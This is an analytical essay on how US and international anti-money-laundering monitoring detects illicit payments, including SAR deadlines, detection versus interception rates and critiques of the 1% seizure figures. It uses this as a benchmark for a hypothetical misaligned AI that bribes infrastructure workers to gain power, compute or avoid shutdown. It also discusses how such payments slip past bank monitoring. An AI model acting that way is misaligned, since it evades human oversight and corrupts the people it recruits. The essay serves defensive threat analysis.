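# Bank anti-money-laundering monitoring as a benchmark for detecting illicit payments

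## How banks look for illicit payments, and why it matters for an AI that bribes workers

Anti-money-laundering (AML) monitoring is how banks look for payments linked to crime. Banks identify their customers, run software over the customers' transactions, and send a confidential report to a national office when something looks wrong. Police, tax and security agencies then search those reports. The system is large and costly, yet official and academic estimates put the share of criminal money that authorities seize at only about 1% or less. That figure is relevant to a newer question from AI safety, which is whether anyone would notice if an AI system were secretly paying people to help it.

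### The laws and the institutions

In the United States, anti-money-laundering monitoring is based on the Bank Secrecy Act (BSA), which Congress passed in 1970 and has since widened, notably in the USA PATRIOT Act of 2001 and the Anti-Money Laundering Act of 2020. Despite its name, the BSA limits the secrecy of bank accounts. It lets the Treasury require banks and other businesses to keep records and file reports with the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a Treasury bureau. According to FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026), about 335,000 registered institutions and other filers submit these reports.

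Two kinds of report matter most here. A bank automatically files a currency transaction report when a customer moves more than $10,000 in cash in a day, whether at once or in smaller amounts, even if nobody suspects anything. The report covers only notes and coins, so a bank transfer of $50,000 does not trigger one. A bank files a suspicious activity report (SAR) when someone there has looked at a transaction and judged it suspicious. In fiscal year 2025, FinCEN received 21.5 million currency transaction reports and 4.8 million SARs. The $10,000 threshold can also change. An order that FinCEN reissued in September 2026 requires money-transfer and similar businesses in certain zip codes near the Mexican border to report cash transactions of $1,000 or more, as Morrison Foerster's *The Anti-Money Laundering Quarterly* (2026) explains.

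FinCEN is the American financial intelligence unit (FIU). Under the international standard, which CFATF's *Recommendation 29* reproduces, every country should set up an FIU as the national centre that receives suspicious transaction reports, analyses them and passes on the results. FIUs also exchange information across borders through the Egmont Group, a network with 182 members.

That standard comes from the Financial Action Task Force (FATF). The G7 countries founded it in 1989, and it now has 40 members and nine regional sister bodies, according to Mongolbank's *The Financial Action Task Force (FATF)*. More than 200 jurisdictions have committed to its 40 Recommendations. FATF can send assessors to a country, publish the grades they give, and put countries with serious weaknesses on a public "grey list". It added Iraq and Bosnia and Herzegovina to that list in June 2026, the U.S. Treasury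 reported. FATF does not investigate cases and cannot seize or confiscate money.

FATF published its latest grades for the United States on 1 December 2026. *FATF US evaluation 2026* (Pycraft, 2026) reports high or substantial marks on nine of eleven outcomes, with financial intelligence and asset recovery among the strengths. A good mark means that assessors judged the AML system to be working well, but it doesn't measure how much criminal money the system stops. In *Dirty Money and Policy Gaps*, El Khoury (2026), a lawyer at the International Monetary Fund, describes the results of heavy public and private investment in AML systems as limited.

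### One payment, step by step

In a hypothetical case, a crane technician at an American port receives $8,000 by bank transfer on 2 March from a small company that has never paid him before. The payment reference is "consulting".

The first check took place years earlier, when the technician opened his account. FATF's standard on customer due diligence forbids anonymous accounts and requires a bank to check a customer's identity at the start of the relationship. So the technician's bank knows his name and has some idea of what normally comes into the account. The company's bank ran its own checks on the company, but tracing the people behind a company can be much harder. Pycraft notes that the United States was rated Low for transparency of ownership in its evaluation, the same rating as in 2016. Since that evaluation, a FinCEN rule of August 2026 has permanently exempted domestic companies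 from reporting their owners to FinCEN's register.

The bank then applies monitoring rules that it sets for itself. *Assessing Compliance with BSA Regulatory Requirements*, the manual US bank examiners work from, describes several kinds. It comes from the FFIEC, the joint council of the federal bank regulators. In the simplest kind, staff read through a printed or on-screen list of transactions, such as all cash transactions between $7,000 and $10,000. Larger banks use software that applies many rules at once. One rule might flag $3,000 cash deposits that add up to $30,000 over 15 days, a pattern typical of people splitting their cash to stay under the reporting threshold. More adaptive systems compare an account with its own history or with a group of similar customers. Some lists come out daily, and others cover a rolling 30 days.

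The technician's $8,000 might trigger a rule about unusual incoming transfers. If it doesn't, the payment will probably go undetected unless a bank employee happens to notice it or the police ask about him for some other reason. Regulators at the FFIEC accept that a bank cannot, as a practical matter, detect and report every potentially illicit transaction, and they tell examiners to concentrate on the bank's procedures.

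Suppose the rule triggers an alert on 31 March. An alert has little legal weight. People sell houses, inherit money and receive gifts, and all of these look odd next to an ordinary month's wages. An analyst in the bank's compliance department has to work out whether there is an innocent explanation, using the account history, the customer file and searches of the news and the web. The bank may also ask the customer. According to Morrison Foerster, US regulators confirmed in September 2026 that banks can ask about the purpose of a transaction or the source of funds, provided they do not reveal that a suspicious activity report (SAR) exists.

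The bank has no fixed deadline for this review. FFIEC asks only that it finish in a "reasonable period of time", which depends on the case. The analyst then makes a recommendation, and an officer or a committee decides whether to file. FFIEC's manual describes that decision as "inherently subjective". The bank does not have to establish what crime, if any, is behind the payment, because investigating crimes is law enforcement's job.

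Say the bank concludes on 20 April that it has no reasonable explanation for the $8,000. Now it must file. The federal rule, set out in eCFR's *Reports by banks of suspicious transactions*, covers transactions that involve or add up to at least $5,000 where the bank knows, suspects or has reason to suspect one of the following:

- the money comes from crime, or the transaction is meant to disguise such money;
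- the customer has arranged the transaction to evade the reporting rules;
- the transaction has no apparent lawful purpose, or is out of character for the customer, and the bank can find no reasonable explanation.

Below $5,000, a bank may file a report but generally does not have to. The deadline is 30 days after the bank first detects the facts that justify a report, or 60 days if it cannot identify a suspect. The FFIEC states explicitly that this period starts when a review finds the activity suspicious, not when the alert is generated. The report on the technician is therefore due by 20 May, 79 days after the money arrived.

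The payment has therefore usually gone through by the time the bank files the report. This is a safe inference from the deadlines, because a bank transfer usually takes between a few seconds and a few days, and the SAR rule doesn't require the bank to hold the money while it decides whether to file. For urgent matters, such as a laundering scheme still in progress, the bank must also telephone law enforcement immediately. The bank must not tell the technician about the report. It may keep his account open, and law enforcement sometimes asks banks to do this so that it can keep watching the account.

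If the payments continue, the follow-up takes even longer. NYU's *The Federal Financial Institution Regulators’ New Guidance on Filing Suspicious Activity Reports* (2025) sets out the timeline in the October 2025 guidance. Counting from the day of detection, the bank files a first SAR by day 30, then 90 days of further activity pass, and the bank files a second SAR by day 150. For the technician, the second deadline is 17 September.

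The report sits in FinCEN's database, which 464 federal, state and local agencies can search. Users ran about 2.5 million searches with FinCEN's search tool in fiscal 2025, and a few federal agencies with a direct data link ran another 61 million. An investigator who already has the technician's name will find the report quickly. If nobody has his name, someone has to pick the report out from the other filings. Review teams in all 94 federal judicial districts do some of this work. The IRS says they meet regularly to read the filings and hand promising ones to an agency. There is no deadline for either the searches or the reviews.

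An investigator who finds the report can also ask banks across the country, through FinCEN, whether they hold accounts for a person whom credible evidence links to money laundering or terrorism. In fiscal 2025, agencies made 1,065 such requests about 6,883 subjects and got 64,259 positive answers.

The next step is to freeze the money, which works only if the suspicion arises before the money has left. American investigators ordinarily need a court warrant or order to do this. In many other countries, the FIU can stop a payment for a short time. Stroligo, Intscher and Davis-Crockwell (2014), in *Suspending Suspicious Transactions*, counted at least 79 jurisdictions with that power. A Council of Europe treaty requires its parties to let the FIU or another authority suspend a suspicious transaction while it confirms the suspicion, and FATF strengthened its standards on recovering criminal assets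 in 2023, including on such suspensions, according to Egmont Group's *Increasing FIUs’ Effectiveness in the Asset Recovery Process* (2025).

Acting quickly can make a large difference to how much stolen money is frozen. FinCEN runs a Rapid Response Program for victims of online fraud, such as companies tricked into paying a false invoice. In fiscal 2025, victims and their banks reported $362.6 million to the program, and its partners froze $182.2 million, about half. In these cases the victim reports the fraud without waiting for a monitoring rule to flag the payment.

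Confiscation is the last step, and the courts decide it. A prosecutor has to show that the money came from a crime or was used in one, either in a criminal case or in a separate civil action against the property. This commonly takes months or years, and the government does not always get to keep the money it freezes. FinCEN reports average totals of $799 million seized and $454 million forfeited in tax investigators' cases from fiscal 2023 to 2025 in which the main subject had at least one BSA filing.

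### The threat and the proposed safeguard

A misaligned AI, meaning one that pursues goals its developers did not intend, might seek electricity, computing hardware or freedom from being switched off. For now, it would depend on people for all of these, because it cannot yet run power plants, data centers or ports without them. Infrastructure workers, meaning people whose jobs give them physical or operational control over something the AI would need, would therefore be very useful to it. The AI could deceive or threaten these workers, but it could also pay them to let a container through, leave a server rack running or ignore an alarm. A worker could take the money without knowing who was offering it.

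Financial monitoring is one proposed safeguard. A bribe that passes through a bank leaves a record, and the machinery for reading such records already exists and covers almost everyone with an account. If it flagged even a fair share of the payments, investigators might discover the scheme while it was still small, and the AI would have to treat every recruit as a risk. The sceptical reply points to the record of AML monitoring against ordinary crime. Laid out in full, it has four premises:

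1. Bank monitoring catches a very small share of illicit money.
2. That share tells us the chance that a given illicit payment is noticed.
3. An AI's payments to infrastructure workers are no easier to notice than illicit payments in general.
4. Whoever watches those workers has no better means than the banks.

Therefore, monitoring would miss nearly all such payments.

The argument needs all four premises. The small share in the first is a ratio between two sums of money, and the second is needed to turn it into odds for a single transfer like the technician's $8,000. The third applies those odds, which are based on drug dealers, fraudsters and tax evaders, to a payer with quite different aims. The fourth is needed because a port operator or a security agency could also watch the technician, and might know things about him that his bank does not. If any premise fails, the conclusion might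 still be true, but the 1% figure would not be enough to establish it.

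## Five measures of how well monitoring works

The second premise treats a ratio between two sums of money as the probability that somebody notices a payment. The UN Office on Drugs and Crime (UNODC) made the same mistake in *Estimating illicit financial flows resulting from drug trafficking* (2011). UNODC uses "interception rate" for the share of laundered money that authorities seize and freeze. In its conclusions, it then calls the "success rate" of identifying criminal money flows limited, citing the share seized, which it puts below 1%. But authorities can identify money without seizing it, so the two rates can differ widely, as an invented example shows.

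A hypothetical bank handles 1,000,000 payments in a year. Of these, 1,000 are illicit, each for $10,000, for a total of $10 million. The bank files 500 reports, each about one payment, and 100 of them concern illicit payments. Police act on 20 of the 500 reports, and courts confiscate $10,000. Some years later, courts have convicted 50 of the people behind the illicit payments, regardless of how the police found them, and 40 of them had a report on file.

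### Five scores for one bank

| Measure | Formula | Invented example | Question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interception rate | criminal money frozen or confiscated ÷ all criminal money | $10,000 ÷ $10,000,000 = 0.1% | How much of their money do criminals lose? |
| Detection rate | illicit payments flagged ÷ all illicit payments | 100 ÷ 1,000 = 10% | What are the odds that the bank flags an illicit payment? |
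| Precision | reports on illicit payments ÷ all reports | 100 ÷ 500 = 20% | How often is a report right? |
| Use rate | reports that investigators act on ÷ all reports | 20 ÷ 500 = 4% | How often does a report lead to action? |
| Look-back rate | known offenders with a report on file ÷ all known offenders | 40 ÷ 50 = 80% | Of the offenders police found, how many had a bank reported? |

The 0.1% and 80% figures are both correct, and people can quote the first to argue for abolishing the system or the second to argue for expanding it.

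Researchers who build monitoring software routinely use precision and the detection rate, which they call "recall". They avoid accuracy, the share of all payments that the software classifies correctly. *Explainable and Trustworthy AI for Anti-Money Laundering* (2026) rejects accuracy as uninformative for data in which 0.10% of transactions are illicit, the same share as in the example. The invented bank misses 900 illicit payments and wrongly reports 400 innocent ones, so its accuracy is 99.87%. A bank that never filed a report would have a higher accuracy, 99.90%.

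A bank can also raise its detection rate by reporting more. If the invented bank filed 2,000 reports and 200 of them concerned illicit payments, its detection rate would double to 20% and its precision would halve to 10%. A detection rate is therefore of little use without the workload that produced it. *Detecting Money Laundering in Rwandan Mobile Money* (2026) deals with this by giving the detection rate at a precision of about 90%, along with the number of alerts per 10,000 transactions, on the reasoning that each alert takes an analyst about an hour. It also gives the share of laundering found among the highest-scoring transactions, since analysts with limited time start at the top of the list.

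Researchers can calculate these figures because their test data have labels showing which transactions count as illicit. A real bank has no such labels for the illicit payments it missed. Precision and the use rate require only that somebody follow up the reports, and the look-back rate requires only a list of offenders. The detection rate, however, requires a count of all illicit payments, including those nobody noticed.

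Official statistics don't fill this gap. Levi (2020) points out in *Evaluating the Control of Money Laundering and Its Underlying Offences* that they mostly count activity, such as reports and prosecutions, which people often confuse with outcomes like less crime. The number of reports is especially hard to interpret. According to Ferwerda (2018), in *The Effectiveness of Anti-Money Laundering Policy*, a rise could mean that there is more laundering, that better detection has driven some of it away, or that banks are catching more of an unchanged amount.

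The look-back rate is easier to obtain, but it covers only the offenders police found. Suppose 500 people made the invented bank's 1,000 illicit payments, and courts convicted 50 of them. If 40 of those 50 had a report on file, the look-back rate is 80%. But if only 20 of the other 450 had one, the bank reported 60 of the 500 people, or 12%. Reports help police catch people, so people with reports are likely to be overrepresented among those convicted.

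A look-back rate also does not show whether the report started the case, because a bank might file only after it reads about an arrest. The IRS reports that in fiscal 2025, nearly 80% of its criminal investigations had a main subject with a SAR, but only 11.7% originated from a filing under the Bank Secrecy Act.

### What a low interception rate leaves open

Three steps separate the invented bank's $10 million of illicit payments from the $10,000 that courts confiscate. The bank flags a tenth of the money, or $1 million. Suppose that all 20 reports on which police act concern illicit payments. Police then act on $200,000, a fifth of the flagged money, and courts confiscate a twentieth of the $200,000. The interception rate is the product of the three shares:

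0.10 × 0.20 × 0.05 = 0.001, or 0.1%

The 0.1% interception rate alone is not enough to work out the first share, which is the detection rate here because all the payments are the same size. A bank that flagged every illicit payment would have the same interception rate if police acted on 1% of the flagged money and courts confiscated a tenth of that. So would a bank that flagged one illicit payment in 1,000, if courts confiscated all of it. The detection rate could even be zero, if police found the $10,000 in the boot of a car during a drugs raid.

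Real payments also differ in size, which widens the gap between the two rates. The interception rate counts dollars, so one $5 million transfer counts as much as 625 payments like the crane technician's $8,000. An annual figure may also compare this year's confiscations with a different year's crimes, because, as Levi notes, identifying and recovering criminal money often takes longer than a year.

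Some evidence suggests that bank reports are useful even where little money is recovered. Nazzari and Reuter (2025), in *How Well Does the Money Laundering Control System Work?*, find no sign that laundering is declining or becoming harder or more expensive, but they do find that the system helps the authorities enforce the law against criminal enterprises. In the United States, reports frequently support investigations of drug traffickers and human smugglers by adding details or corroborating other evidence, according to the summary in Global Anticorruption Blog's *Are Money Laundering Laws of Any Value?* (2025). An interception rate reflects this help only when it leads to a seizure.

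Whether that matters depends on what the system is for, and officials don't agree. When Ferwerda and other researchers asked policy makers, practitioners and prosecutors around the European Union, the answers included reducing crime, confiscating criminal assets and complying with FATF's recommendations. Ronald Pol, in a paper quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The Anti-Money Laundering Fraud* (2021), gives AML policy a "success rate" of 0.1%, where success means taking money from criminals. UNODC, however, says the main purpose is to follow the money to detect the crimes behind it and dismantle the groups involved. That purpose is much closer to what someone worried about a bribed worker would want.

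### One payment and a whole scheme

A bribe can come in instalments, and one payer may be bribing several workers. The payer then has to worry about whether the bank flags any of the payments. Security engineers have a standard formula for this kind of problem. Sandia National Laboratories' *Evaluation of Physical Protection Systems* (2007), training material on protecting nuclear sites, applies it to an intruder who has to pass several sensors. For n payments, each with a chance p of a flag, the chance of at least one flag is

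1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Here 1 − p is the chance that one payment gets through, (1 − p)^n is the chance that all n payments do, and 1 − (1 − p)^n is the chance that at least one is flagged. The formula holds only if the payments are independent, meaning that a flag on one does not change the probability of a flag on another.

With twelve monthly payments, the chance of at least one flag is about 11% if p is 1% and about 72% if p is 10%. The chance also rises with the number of workers. If the payer sends twelve payments to each of 20 workers, the chance of at least one flag among the 240 payments is about 91% even if p is 1%. So even if the second premise were right and the chance of noticing a single payment were 1%, it would not follow that a large scheme would probably go unnoticed.

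The assumption that payments are flagged independently is weak, because payments in one scheme are likely to resemble each other, with the same sender, similar amounts and the same kind of payment reference. If the first payment doesn't match any of the bank's rules, the twelfth probably won't either. In an extreme case, all the payments in one scheme out of ten match a rule and none in the other nine do. The average chance of a flag per payment is still 10%, but the chance of at least one flag in a scheme of twelve payments is also 10%, rather than the 72% it would be if flags were independent.

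In an intermediate case, half of all schemes have a 19% chance of a flag per payment and the other half have a 1% chance, so the average is again 10%. Over twelve payments, the chance of at least one flag is about 92% for the first half and 11% for the second, or 52% overall. Differences between schemes always lower the overall chance, because many of the flags fall on schemes that already have one.

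Criminals can also make payments alike on purpose. In "smurfing", they split a large transaction into smaller ones below an alert threshold, so a rule based on that threshold misses them all. *Searching for Smurfs* (2023) looks for this practice by comparing the number of transactions just below a threshold with the number expected if nobody were splitting payments. In simulations, the method could detect smurfing that affected as few as 0.1–0.5% of transactions. In real data, it found no evidence that launderers knew the thresholds.

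Repetition sometimes helps the bank, because twelve consulting fees from an unknown company form a pattern that one fee does not, and software that examines a whole account may detect it. *TRACK* (2026) tests such a method, which treats each account as a bag of transactions and scores the bag. The formula therefore usually gives too high a figure for a scheme, but not always. A flag on one of 240 payments gives an investigator one odd payment to one worker, and somebody still has to connect it to the other 19 workers to discover the scheme.

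### Whether the flag comes in time

A flag can't prevent harm if nobody reads it until the harm is done. In its calculations, Sandia counts only detections made by the "critical detection point", the last point at which detecting the intruder still leaves the guards enough time to stop him.

In the worked example, an intruder trying to destroy a pump must get through a fence, an outer door, a wall and an inner door, where the chances of detecting him are 10%, 60%, 70% and 90%. The formula for repeated chances gives a 98.9% chance of detecting him at least once before he reaches the pump. But the guards need 120 seconds to respond. The intruder needs another 224 seconds to finish after the outer door but only 104 after the wall, so only detection at the fence or the outer door is early enough, and the chance of interrupting him is 64%. By the same arithmetic, cutting the response time to 40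 seconds would raise that chance to 89% without new sensors, because detection at the wall would then also be early enough.

*Physical Protection System Design* (Aragon, 2013) illustrates three ways such a system can fail: it detects the intruder too late, delays the intruder too little, or responds too slowly. Bank monitoring is vulnerable to all three, since alerts come late, payments go through in the meantime and reports can sit unread. If the payer wants the crane technician to let a container through in April, a report filed on the due date of 20 May comes too late to stop the container, although it might still help police find the payer or other bribed workers.

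A longer scheme gives the bank more time. If the payments continue, the bank can report them again, and NCUA (2025), the US regulator of credit unions, explains that the schedule putting the second report at day 150 is optional. Even so, delay considerably reduces the chance of a flag early enough for police to act. Suppose there are twelve monthly payments, each with an independent 10% chance of a flag, and the worker does the damage on the day of the last one. If four and a half months pass between a payment and any police action on it, only the first seven payments can lead to action in time. The chance of a useful flag then drops from 72% to 52%.

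Police also have to act on the flag. At the invented bank, they act on at most 20 of the 100 reports about illicit payments, so the chance that a given payment leads to police action is at most 2%. Over seven payments, the chance that at least one does is at most about 13%.

Stopping a bribed worker depends on this last kind of figure, the chance that someone acts on a flag before the worker does the damage. None of the five measures gives it directly. The detection rate comes closest, provided it counts workers or schemes instead of single payments, and someone reads the reports and acts on them in time. The interception rate is of little use here, because a court that confiscates the $8,000 a year later is too late to stop the worker. The second premise therefore fails as it stands, since a 1% interception rate does not measure the odds of noticing the technician's payment. Those odds could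 still be poor, and a bank that flags one illicit payment in ten may give police only a small chance of stopping the worker in time.

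## Estimates of how much criminal money is intercepted

The first premise, that bank monitoring catches a very small share of illicit money, rests mainly on three published estimates. Two are global and come from UNODC's 2011 report and Pol's *Anti-money laundering* (2020). The third covers the European Union and comes from *Criminal Asset Recovery in the EU* (2016), a survey by Europol, the EU's police agency. All three are interception rates, which are recalculated in the table.

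| Estimate | Money intercepted | Criminal money | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| UNODC, share of laundered money | $3.1 billion seized (2010 or latest year) | $1.6 trillion (2009) | 0.19% |
| UNODC, share of all criminal proceeds | $3.1 billion seized (2010 or latest year) | $2.1 trillion (2009) | 0.15% |
| Europol, frozen | €2.4 billion a year (2010–2014) | €110 billion (2010) | 2.2% |
| Europol, confiscated | €1.2 billion a year (2010–2014) | €110 billion (2010) | 1.1% |
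| Pol | $3 billion a year | $3 trillion a year | 0.1% |

Europol's estimate of the share of criminal income that is frozen is more than ten times UNODC's. Europol found frozen money equal to 0.018% of gross domestic product (GDP), compared with about 0.005% for UNODC. It also used a lower estimate of criminal income, 0.9% of GDP compared with 2.7%. Each difference accounts for roughly a factor of three.

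In a footnote, Europol instead attributes its higher rates to comparing seizures with all criminal proceeds, not only the laundered part. But dividing by all proceeds gives a lower rate, because they are the larger sum. If Europol had used UNODC's estimate that criminals earn 3.6% of GDP, its two rates would have been 0.5% and 0.25%.

### How UNODC reached 0.2%

The often-quoted estimate of 0.2% is $3.1 billion divided by $1.6 trillion. The $3.1 billion comes from US State Department data on seizures connected with money laundering in 38 of 62 countries. More than 80% of it was seized in North America, which leaves less than $620 million for everywhere else.

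UNODC's figure is almost certainly too low. According to Europol, 14 European asset recovery offices, the national units that trace criminal property, froze a combined €950 million or so in 2010, and this excludes the office with the largest total. Some of that property may have been unrelated to laundering cases, but the gap is wide enough to suggest that UNODC undercounted.

For the $1.6 trillion, UNODC made no new measurement of crime as a whole. It averaged four older estimates of laundered money, each expressed as a share of world GDP:

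- **2.4%**, from a model that FATF built in the late 1980s. UNODC updated it with $322 billion of drug sales in 2003, assumed that criminals launder about 70% of that, and assumed that drugs account for a quarter of all laundered money.
- **2.5%**, from national estimates for six rich countries. UNODC scaled these up to the world, which gave criminal proceeds of 3.5% of GDP, and again took 70%.
- **3.6%**, from an estimate of "dirty money" crossing borders in the early 2000s by Raymond Baker, who founded the campaign group Global Financial Integrity.
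- **2.5%**, from studies by ten authors covering 1994 to 2009. Their average for criminal proceeds was 3.6% of GDP, and UNODC took 70% of that too.

The average is about 2.7%, and 2.7% of a $58 trillion world economy is $1.6 trillion.

These methods share assumptions and data, which makes their agreement less surprising than UNODC suggested. Three of the four assume that 70% of criminal income is laundered, a figure that goes back to FATF's view of the drug trade in the 1980s. When UNODC looked for evidence on this share, it found mostly other authors' assumptions. The first estimate is based on UNODC's own figure for drug sales in 2003, which also supplies half the total in one of the studies behind the fourth. The estimates in those studies range from about 1% to 9.5% of world GDP.

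Baker's estimate differs from the others because about two thirds of it is mispriced trade and similar commercial schemes, mostly for avoiding tax. UN News' *New UN report says criminals may have laundered $1.6 trillion in 2009* describes the figure for criminal proceeds as excluding tax evasion, but the laundering total includes tax-related money from Baker's estimate. Keeping only the criminal third of Baker's figure would lower the average to about 2.15% of GDP, or $1.25 trillion, and raise the interception rate to 0.25%.

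UNODC also pointed out that its result falls within the International Monetary Fund's (IMF) well-known range of 2–5% of GDP, but this is weak support. The Commission of Inquiry into Money Laundering in British Columbia traced the range to a 1998 speech by Michel Camdessus, then head of the IMF, and its *Overview Report* states that nobody knows what method produced it. In 2015, Canada's financial intelligence unit rejected the range as a way of measuring laundering. From 1996 to 2000, FATF tried to make global estimates more scientific but failed, largely for lack of data.

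UNODC reports two older rates for the United States that are similarly low. Baker compared the roughly $250 million captured each year with $250 billion of dirty money entering the country in the late 1990s, a rate of 0.1%. Reuter and another economist, Edwin Truman, cited about $665 million in restitution and fines in 2001, against some $300 billion laundered. UNODC gives the second rate as 0.4%, but $665 million is about 0.2% of $300 billion.

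### The office Europol left out

Europol surveyed asset recovery offices across the EU's then 28 member states. Twenty-one offices supplied figures for assets frozen in 2010–2014, and 15 supplied figures for confiscated assets. Because many offices supplied no figures, Europol estimated the EU totals from those that did. For frozen assets, it calculated each office's yearly average, dropped the highest and the lowest, and took the mean of the rest, which was €96.3 million. That was about 0.018% of the responding countries' average GDP. Europol assumed that the same percentage held for the whole EU, which gave an estimate of €2.4 billion frozen a year. The same method gave €1.2 billion a year for confiscated assets.

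Dropping the extremes is a normal precaution against outliers, but it matters a great deal here. Depending on the year, the largest amount that any one office reported freezing was between €4.4 billion and €9.1 billion, and the largest amount confiscated was between €1.5 billion and €4.0 billion. So in every year of the survey, a single office reported more than Europol's estimate for the entire EU. These maximums averaged €6.5 billion frozen and €2.2 billion confiscated, which on their own are 5.9% and 2.0% of €110 billion.

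The rate should be raised to 6% only with caution. Europol warns that some offices reported the value held at a given time instead of the amount added that year, and counting the same holdings every year would inflate the total. Offices also valued property in different ways. Europol calls its figures conservative, which seems fair.

Europol also concluded from the survey that about half of all frozen assets are eventually confiscated. The frozen and confiscated sums come from different groups of offices, and confiscation typically happens three to six years after freezing, so the estimate doesn't compare the same money at both stages.

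The €110 billion figure comes from researchers at Transcrime, an Italian crime research centre, who estimated the income of illicit markets in the EU at 0.9% of the EU's 2010 GDP. Europol itself called many estimates of criminal income "mythical numbers", a phrase it borrowed from Reuter. In 2023 Europol put recovery at below 2%, but this is only an upper limit, so it does not show whether authorities had become better at recovering money since the earlier survey.

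### Pol's 0.1% and the figures since

Pol's rate is the lowest of the three and the hardest to trace. The passage that Marginal Revolution quotes compares $3 billion recovered with $3 trillion of criminal funds and gives no source for either number. Both resemble UNODC figures, though. UNODC counted $3.1 billion of seizures, and its 3.6% of world GDP would have been about $3.1 trillion in the late 2010s, when world GDP was around $85 trillion.

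If Pol's figures do come from there, the 0.1% is UNODC's estimate recalculated with the old numerator and a new denominator. A rate calculated this way falls whenever the world economy grows, even if the police seize more. Elsewhere in the same article, Pol gives the impact on criminal finances as "less than 0.1 percent" and writes that criminals keep up to 99.95% of their proceeds, which implies a rate as low as 0.05%. Pol warns that the data are "poorly validated" and that the findings cannot be definitive.

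Publications from 2025 mostly repeat these numbers. *No Country for Dirty Money?* (Fracassi, Lee and Roukny, 2025) puts the share of illicit funds that authorities intercept at between 0.1% and 1.1%, citing UNODC, Europol and earlier work by Pol. It also reports a 2025 estimate from the Global Coalition to Fight Financial Crime that criminal proceeds total $3.6 trillion worldwide and that $2.7 trillion is laundered. Those sums are 3.6% and 2.7% of world GDP, the same percentages that UNODC published in 2011.

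In May 2025, FATF, INTERPOL and UNODC jointly called on countries to recover more criminal assets. According to INTERPOL's *Critical measures needed to fight money laundering and terrorist financing* (2025), FATF's network of assessors found that almost 80% of countries have low or moderate effectiveness at this. The figure is based on assessors' grades of countries, so it doesn't measure the share of criminal money recovered.

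Levi, Reuter and the sociologist Terence Halliday doubt that the grades measure results. Pol quotes them as writing that FATF's system bears little resemblance to what social scientists call evaluation, which is finding out how well a policy achieves its goals.

FinCEN's 2026 figures measure the money seized and forfeited in tax investigators' cases, but they come without an estimate of criminal income. So none of these figures from 2025 and 2026 is based on a new measurement of criminal income.

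### How far the objections move the rate

Critics make three main objections to these rates, and they do not all push in the same direction.

The most basic problem with these estimates is that their denominators are guesses. Levi describes the global totals as "facts by repetition" and finds no evidence that anyone uses them as a baseline for judging policy. Reuter, whom UNODC quotes, thought such totals gave an order of magnitude at best, but were still useful for showing that laundering is large enough to deserve attention. The Commission of Inquiry into Money Laundering in British Columbia cites earlier work in which Levi and a co-author thought the evidence could not narrow an estimate to less than a tenfold range.

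National figures show how uncertain these estimates are. In Australia, researchers put criminal proceeds at 2.8% of GDP for 1998 and 1.5% for 2003, a difference due mainly to a revised estimate of fraud. In the United States, estimated illicit income in 2000 was $779 billion including tax evasion and $224 billion excluding it. An Italian business association put organised crime's income at 8.9% of Italy's GDP, and UNODC cut this to 5.7% after replacing the association's figure for drug sales with a more plausible one.

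A second objection is that much criminal income never needs laundering. Sharman (2025), in *The Sixth Bahamas Conference on Financial Crime*, summarises Nazzari and Reuter's argument that drug dealers receive cash, buy more drugs with some of it, and live on the rest. In its model of the cocaine trade, UNODC calculated that 92% of wholesale profits were available for laundering but only 46% of retail profits, because small dealers spend most of what they earn. UNODC also estimated that traffickers may smuggle about 45% of US drug receipts out of the country as banknotes.

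This objection is weaker against UNODC's 0.2% than against Europol's rates, because UNODC had already excluded money that criminals don't launder. But UNODC largely assumed the share to exclude. The past estimates it surveyed for the laundered share ranged from about 40% to 80% of proceeds.

The third objection is that the numerator counts all seizures as successes for bank monitoring, which makes monitoring look better than it is. Police also find criminal money by searching houses, stopping cars and questioning suspects, and some of these seizures did not result from a bank report. At the IRS, 11.7% of investigations originated from a Bank Secrecy Act filing, which gives a rough idea of the effect. That is a share of one agency's cases, not of money seized worldwide, so applying it to UNODC's total is only an illustration.

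The table starts from UNODC's rate and changes one thing at a time, then combines some of the changes. It converts Europol's euro figures to dollars at about $1.33 per euro, roughly the average for 2010–2014.

| Change to UNODC's estimate | Calculation ($ billion) | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 3.1 ÷ 1,600 | 0.19% |
| Criminals launder only 40% of their $2.1 trillion | 3.1 ÷ 840 | 0.37% |
| The true laundered total is a tenth of the estimate | 3.1 ÷ 160 | 1.9% |
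| Add Europol's €2.4 billion of frozen assets | 6.3 ÷ 1,600 | 0.39% |
| Also add the €6.5 billion from the largest office | 15 ÷ 1,600 | 0.9% |
| Count only seizures that began with a bank report (11.7%) | 0.36 ÷ 1,600 | 0.02% |
| Add all the European money, and criminals launder only 40% | 15 ÷ 840 | 1.8% |
| The same, counting only seizures that began with a bank report | 1.8 ÷ 840 | 0.2% |

The rows that add European money overstate the amount intercepted, since they count some seizures twice and may include stock data. Even so, most of the rates are below 1%, and none reaches 2%. The one change that lowers the rate roughly cancels those that raise it, so the last row is back at 0.2%.

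The true rate is probably below 10%. For $15 billion of seizures to be at least 10% of the total, criminals worldwide could launder no more than $150 billion a year. UNODC's model gave an estimate of $53 billion available for laundering from cocaine alone, which would be over a third of that total. The updated FATF model gives an estimate of $220 billion for all laundered drug money, which is well above $150 billion. These estimates are rough too, but they would all have to be much too high for the rate to reach 10%.

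The first premise therefore holds if "catches" means "seizes". The evidence supports only a rough estimate of the seizure rate, around 1% or below. The difference between 0.1% and 1% depends on the choice of denominator.

However, the second objection matters for bribes. Cash that a dealer spends on the street can't trigger an alert at a bank. If a lot of criminal money never reaches a bank, a low interception rate for all criminal money is weak evidence about the odds of intercepting money that does pass through an account, as the crane technician's $8,000 did.

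### Whether the controls deter

Judging monitoring by any of the interception rates so far assumes that its purpose is to take money from criminals, but supporters can reply that its purpose is to deter them. A shop guard may catch very few thieves because few people try to steal from a guarded shop, so the value of goods recovered is a poor measure of the guard's effectiveness. Fracassi and colleagues criticize the published rates for leaving out the crimes that monitoring discourages and the extra trouble it causes launderers. Even Pol (2018), in *Uncomfortable truths?*, treats the share of money seized only as an interim stand-in for effectiveness.

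UNODC contrasts its 0.2% estimate for criminal money with the shares of drugs that authorities seize, which are more than 20% for opiates and more than 40% for cocaine. Despite those seizures, the cocaine market was worth $85 billion a year. An interception rate, whether high or low, therefore doesn't show on its own whether enforcement deters crime. Better evidence would come from what launderers charge, where criminals move their money, and how much crime there is.

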